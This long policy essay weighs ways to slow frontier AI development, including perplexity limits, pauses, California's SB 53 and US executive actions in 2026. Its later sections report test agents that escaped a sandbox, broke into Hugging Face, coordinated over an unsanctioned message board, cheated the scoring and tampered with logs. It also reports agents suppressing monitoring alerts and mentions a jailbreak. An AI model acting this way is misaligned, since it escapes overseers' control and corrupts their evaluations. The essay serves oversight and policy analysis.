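loss = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on that pair, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

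Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's figures, although competitors could then see where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks a perplexity limit is better than a limit on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Unlike MIRI's fixed thresholds, a perplexity limit would account for those gains, because it applies to the trained model regardless of how the developer produced it.

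In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in return on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. The first is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a combined index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

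Developers could also cheat. Kaplan thinks a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less able. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so seem less capable than it was. They would still welcome a limit on perplexity alongside other measures, but think other ways of slowing down would work better.

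Finally, Kaplan worries that the limit would backfire. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

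Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much such a limit could slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If that also held for the leading companies under a limit, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a year's progress would take nearly two years.

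In the earlier example, where a 20% risk shrinks by a twentieth with each year of preparation, dangerous AI would then arrive after about 19 years instead of ten, and the risk would be 7.5% instead of 12%. At the top of Ivanov's range, the risk would be about 10%. These gains are large for a measure that so many experts consider leaky, but they depend on safety work not slowing down too and on nobody cheating.

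Someone would have to prevent cheating. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the game, their proposal therefore only signals good intentions, which raises p but does not change the payoffs. There is some reason to believe OpenAI, because it says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its sandbox in September, "at a real competitive cost".

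On the same day as OpenAI's essay, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks and disclosure would help with verification, and China and the United States both belong to the G20. But the announced subjects do not include penalties or a limit on capability, so the compact would help most if countries are racing mainly out of fear of one another.

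### Would somebody worse take the lead?

Amodei wants legal limits on the speed of AI development but calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Suppose that careful developers would build superintelligence with a 10% risk of catastrophe and careless ones with a 20% risk, and that the careless ones have a one-in-five chance of building it first. The overall risk is 12%. If only the careful developers pause, and the careless ones' chance of being first rises to one in two, the overall risk becomes 15%. The pause then does harm unless the extra time cuts that 15% risk by at least a fifth, to 12% or less.

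This is a strong objection to a long pause by a few companies, but a much weaker one to an agreement that includes their likely successors. The treaty's drafters want such an agreement, which is why they put China at the centre. The objection also depends on how far behind the others are. A developer with a year's lead can stop for three months and still be ahead, and OpenAI remained one of the leading companies after its September pause. Followers who learn from the leaders' models may also slow down when the leaders do. Finally, the objection assumes that today's leaders are the careful ones, which many of their critics deny.

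Whether China would join is uncertain. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is a much smaller step than putting inspectors in data centres, but it lets the two governments practise working together.

### A jump when the pause ends

A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends. If companies keep buying chips while they are barred from training larger models, they can use all of them at once afterward. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year. After a two-year pause, the next run could be 16 times as large as the last one, and developers would have skipped an intermediate model that might have revealed a problem. Ideas can also build up during a pause. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that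 companies held at a perplexity limit could use the wait to find better ways to train.

The jump doesn't by itself cancel the delay. At worst, developers end up where they would have been without the pause, and safety researchers have had two years to study the existing models. But developers lose the chance to correct mistakes in small steps, which is a serious loss if safety depends on that, as it does in Google DeepMind's plan. A pause can avoid much of this loss if it limits chips and research as well as training, as in MIRI's treaty, or if the limit rises gradually, as Altman and Brockman suggest. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they expected the limit to last, which would make the jump smaller.

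### What waiting costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. OpenAI's leaders also gave the benefits as a main reason for building superintelligence. A delay therefore means that some people will die who could have been saved, and supporters of a pause should take those deaths into account.

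About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, each year of delay would result in 30 million deaths. Since about eight billion people are alive, lowering the chance of extinction by a little under 0.4 percentage points would save the same number of lives in expectation. In the running example, each year of preparation removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. The first year of delay lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, which prevents far more deaths than the delay causes. Further years remain worthwhile until the risk is down to about 7.5%, which takes 19 years. If a year of preparation removed only a two-hundredth of the risk, even the first year of delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

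These figures count only people alive today, and giving weight to future generations would justify a longer wait. Waiting would also sacrifice less than it seems to, because none of the proposals would take away existing systems, which researchers could keep using to look for cures. The 2025 signers would allow stronger models too, as long as they were not superintelligent. MIRI's treaty would sacrifice more, because its limit is below the computing power used for GPT-4 and would rule out most new models that might help with medicine.

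## Governments using their power over AI models

OpenAI's proposed limits on AI include no penalty for a company that breaks them, but a government can impose one. A charity has to persuade developers and a company controls only itself, while a government can order every developer on its territory to hand over information, withdraw a product or pay a fine. This power can change developers' incentives in a race. American governments have recently tried using it, so there is some evidence of what it achieves.

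### Two California bills

California has unusual influence over AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered there. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after much of the industry lobbied against it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026.

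| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers whose revenue is above $500 million a year |
| Before training | Write a safety plan, guard against theft, and be able to shut the model down | No specific duty |
| Before release | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
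| Use inside the company | The same ban, except for training and testing | Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit | None |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million |

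SB 1047 would have forbidden some conduct, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe its own precautions in a framework and follow it. A company that follows a weak framework therefore complies, and it can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons. Only a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did nothing to prevent this. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047 would also have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

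Most leading developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so much of what SB 53 requires would have happened anyway. The law makes the practice harder to abandon, and it adds incident reports and protection for employees who report dangers. Safety advocates moved California law from requiring almost nothing to requiring disclosure, but they did not win the state the power to stop a dangerous model. SB 1047 may have helped even though it failed. Newsom objected that it regulated models based on their size rather than on how people use them, and he appointed experts to propose something better. They recommended transparency, and SB 53 follows much of their advice.

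### June and July 2026

The White House issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House had briefly considered requiring licenses for the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, but the order it chose was much milder.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It tells the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". It also tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says it does not create mandatory licensing,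 and it doesn't mention loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review could miss developers who decline to take part and might be too short to find the risks.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and its newly released public version, Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

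The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. The company said the jailbreak had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws that rival models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the report of the jailbreak apparently came from Amazon, and calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

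On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Axios reported that there were around 20 partners and that each needed the government's approval (*OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Late on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted its restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and its two models returned the next day. On 8 July the government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

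Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The description fits OpenAI's case well, since the company had a finished product and waited for permission to sell it. Agencies reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration kept it secret. Conner (2026) points out in an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK AI Security Institute did test an early version of Mythos 5.2, so the framework presumably doesn't forbid all such sharing.

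The legal basis for the June action was weak. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, these rules are a strained fit because Commerce restricted access to answers that the models had not yet written. A rule to add model weights to the list of controlled items might have suited better, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025. According to an analysis in Just Security, courts would quickly block mandatory licensing unless Congress had authorised it. Anthropic complied at once, so the government got what it wanted without first having to defend its reasoning.

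### Did stopping a release lower the risk?

The direct effect was probably small. The suspension lasted about 18 days, or 5% of a year. If attackers could get four-fifths of the same help from other models, the suspension removed about 1% of a year's danger from misuse of these two models. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its rivals' models were just as useful to attackers, but the government's letter contained nothing to counter that claim.

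The indirect effects may be larger. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that greatly advance certain capabilities. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are, which could make the next decision less arbitrary. The 2023 letter did not stop anything despite having more than 30,000 signatures, whereas the government showed that it can remove a leading model from the market within hours.

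But withdrawing a product doesn't stop a company from training a stronger one. As Anthropic describes it, the directive did not order the company to stop training or to keep its American employees from using the models. It did bar foreign employees from using them, which may have slowed some research, but that seems to have been a by-product of using export law.

Much of the danger from superintelligence could arise before a model is released, so a government review at release could miss it. A system that automates AI research is most useful inside the company that built it, and it could escape from there or sabotage its successors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, with six percentage points from models still inside companies and four from released models. A review that blocks half of the dangerous releases lowers the risk to 8%. But if companies respond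 by keeping their strongest models to themselves for longer, and this raises the internal risk by a third, from six points to eight, the total returns to 10%.

Reviews before release could still help with loss of control if they led companies to test models earlier, or if officials learned enough from them to recognise an emergency. The 2026 order is poorly designed for this purpose, because its test measures how well a model can hack, not whether it obeys. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as a shift away from alignment and towards protection against outside attackers.

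President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The government would have known that such a run was under way, but the order gave it no power to stop one. Trump rescinded the order on the first day of his second term.

### A break-in during a test

In the same week that the government cleared GPT-5.6 for sale, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. City & State PA (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" unreleased model in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents reached the internet and broke into a Hugging Face database.

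METR and Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings for 7 to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unsanctioned message board. They quickly found a way to cheat on the test, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have been trying to score well, which makes this another case of reward hacking. Nothing in the findings suggests that they wanted to harm people.

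Requiring a licence to release GPT-5.6 could not have prevented this, because the agents did it during the developer's own testing. Some officials overlooked that the problem arose from what the company was running internally. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, for example, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model.

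### Do warning incidents make governments act?

Many people expect governments to restrict AI once something goes visibly wrong, and Cappelen and colleagues recommend that campaigners use any such accident to push for a ban. The Hugging Face break-in is a fair test of how governments respond to a small warning, because it was frightening and well documented but apparently injured nobody.

State officials did respond. In August, 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, and Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued the company on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and calls it a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community at large (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes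 after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

Bonta calls the break-in one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026) and "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Both could be right, because an attack is easier to foresee if every laboratory has the problem.

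In the lawsuit, Bonta objects to how OpenAI develops and tests models as well as to what it sells. If California wins, a court could therefore impose rules on internal testing, which the federal release controls do not do. But the order would apply only to OpenAI, it could take years, and a judge would have to work out what safe testing requires.

None of these steps gave AI developers a new legal duty. The officials used subpoenas and existing laws. In August the Center for American Progress called two bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to go further. The accord Trump signed with six AI companies in September was voluntary.

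The companies may have changed more than the governments. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Amodei cites the attack as one of two reasons he wants slower progress. OpenAI might have slowed down partly because it feared what officials would do, in which case governments deserve some of the credit.

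It is hard to say what would have happened without the incident. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users, so the company would have faced lawsuits anyway, though probably not about its internal tests. The federal government took its most forceful action in June, before the break-in. It was responding to a reported jailbreak, which officials could stretch an existing law to cover. This suggests that governments act on a warning mainly when it resembles a danger they already know, such as hacking by foreigners. A worse accident might well produce a stronger reaction, but officials would probably still start with their existing powers. Drafting good laws in advance therefore looks more useful than waiting for an accident to make lawmakers willing to write them.

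### What officials can find out

A government can't stop something it doesn't know about. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI, so a rule requiring the company to report such attacks promptly would have achieved little before then. SB 53's reporting rule is also narrow. It covers loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, although it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

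The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Independence was a concern in the July case because the investigators depended on OpenAI for access. A commenter on the *Brief independent investigation* called the company's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents.

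Lawsuits may lead AI companies to publish less about safety problems if their admissions are used against them. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's admissions that its internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Aviation law partly addresses this problem by keeping the safety board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule might work for AI, as long as companies could not use it to hide the underlying facts.

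### Models that nobody can recall

The June directive worked because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic could control. If Anthropic had let people download the weights, copies would have kept running whatever the government ordered. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the release of the weights, before a developer publishes them, and the supply of chips that large models need. The US government may find it difficult to intervene before release, because a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models (Thorlin, 2026, *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*).

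Foreign developers can also publish models that American officials never reviewed. If the best downloadable models are six months behind the best private ones, even a permanent ban on releasing an American model keeps its abilities out of public hands for only about six months. That could be long enough to fix the most serious software flaws the model can find. But a delay of any length would do little about the danger from an ability to design viruses, unless defenders used the time to screen DNA orders or improve other defences.

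### Reversals and rivalry

American policy has changed direction repeatedly. One president required reports on large training runs, and the next abolished the requirement. One administration withdrew a rule on exporting model weights, then used export law against a model ten days after saying there was no licensing requirement. If each new president has an even chance of scrapping a policy, it has a one-in-four chance of surviving two changes of president. A developer planning a training run two years ahead has little reason to prepare for rules that may not last. Statutes are more durable, which is one reason to want Congress involved.

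Secret and improvised powers are also easy to abuse. Since February the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic over labeling the company a "supply chain risk". Conner, who accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, worries that a president could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give early access to political allies. This would be bad for safety as well as for democracy. Companies that think approval depends on pleasing the president will work on that instead of on safeguards. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts. Conner similarly wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

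The federal government and the states also compete for control over AI. In December 2025, Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. California's lawsuit may be harder to block than a new AI law because it relies on general public nuisance law.

The usual worry about restraint is that it will help a rival country. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releasing and exporting American models threaten to slow innovation and hand Chinese developers a victory. Such limits reduce American companies' sales but leave research mostly intact, so a short delay may not shrink America's lead much. A limit on training would shrink it more. National rivalry therefore makes governments more willing to restrict what companies sell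 than what they build, although building superintelligence is probably more dangerous than selling it.
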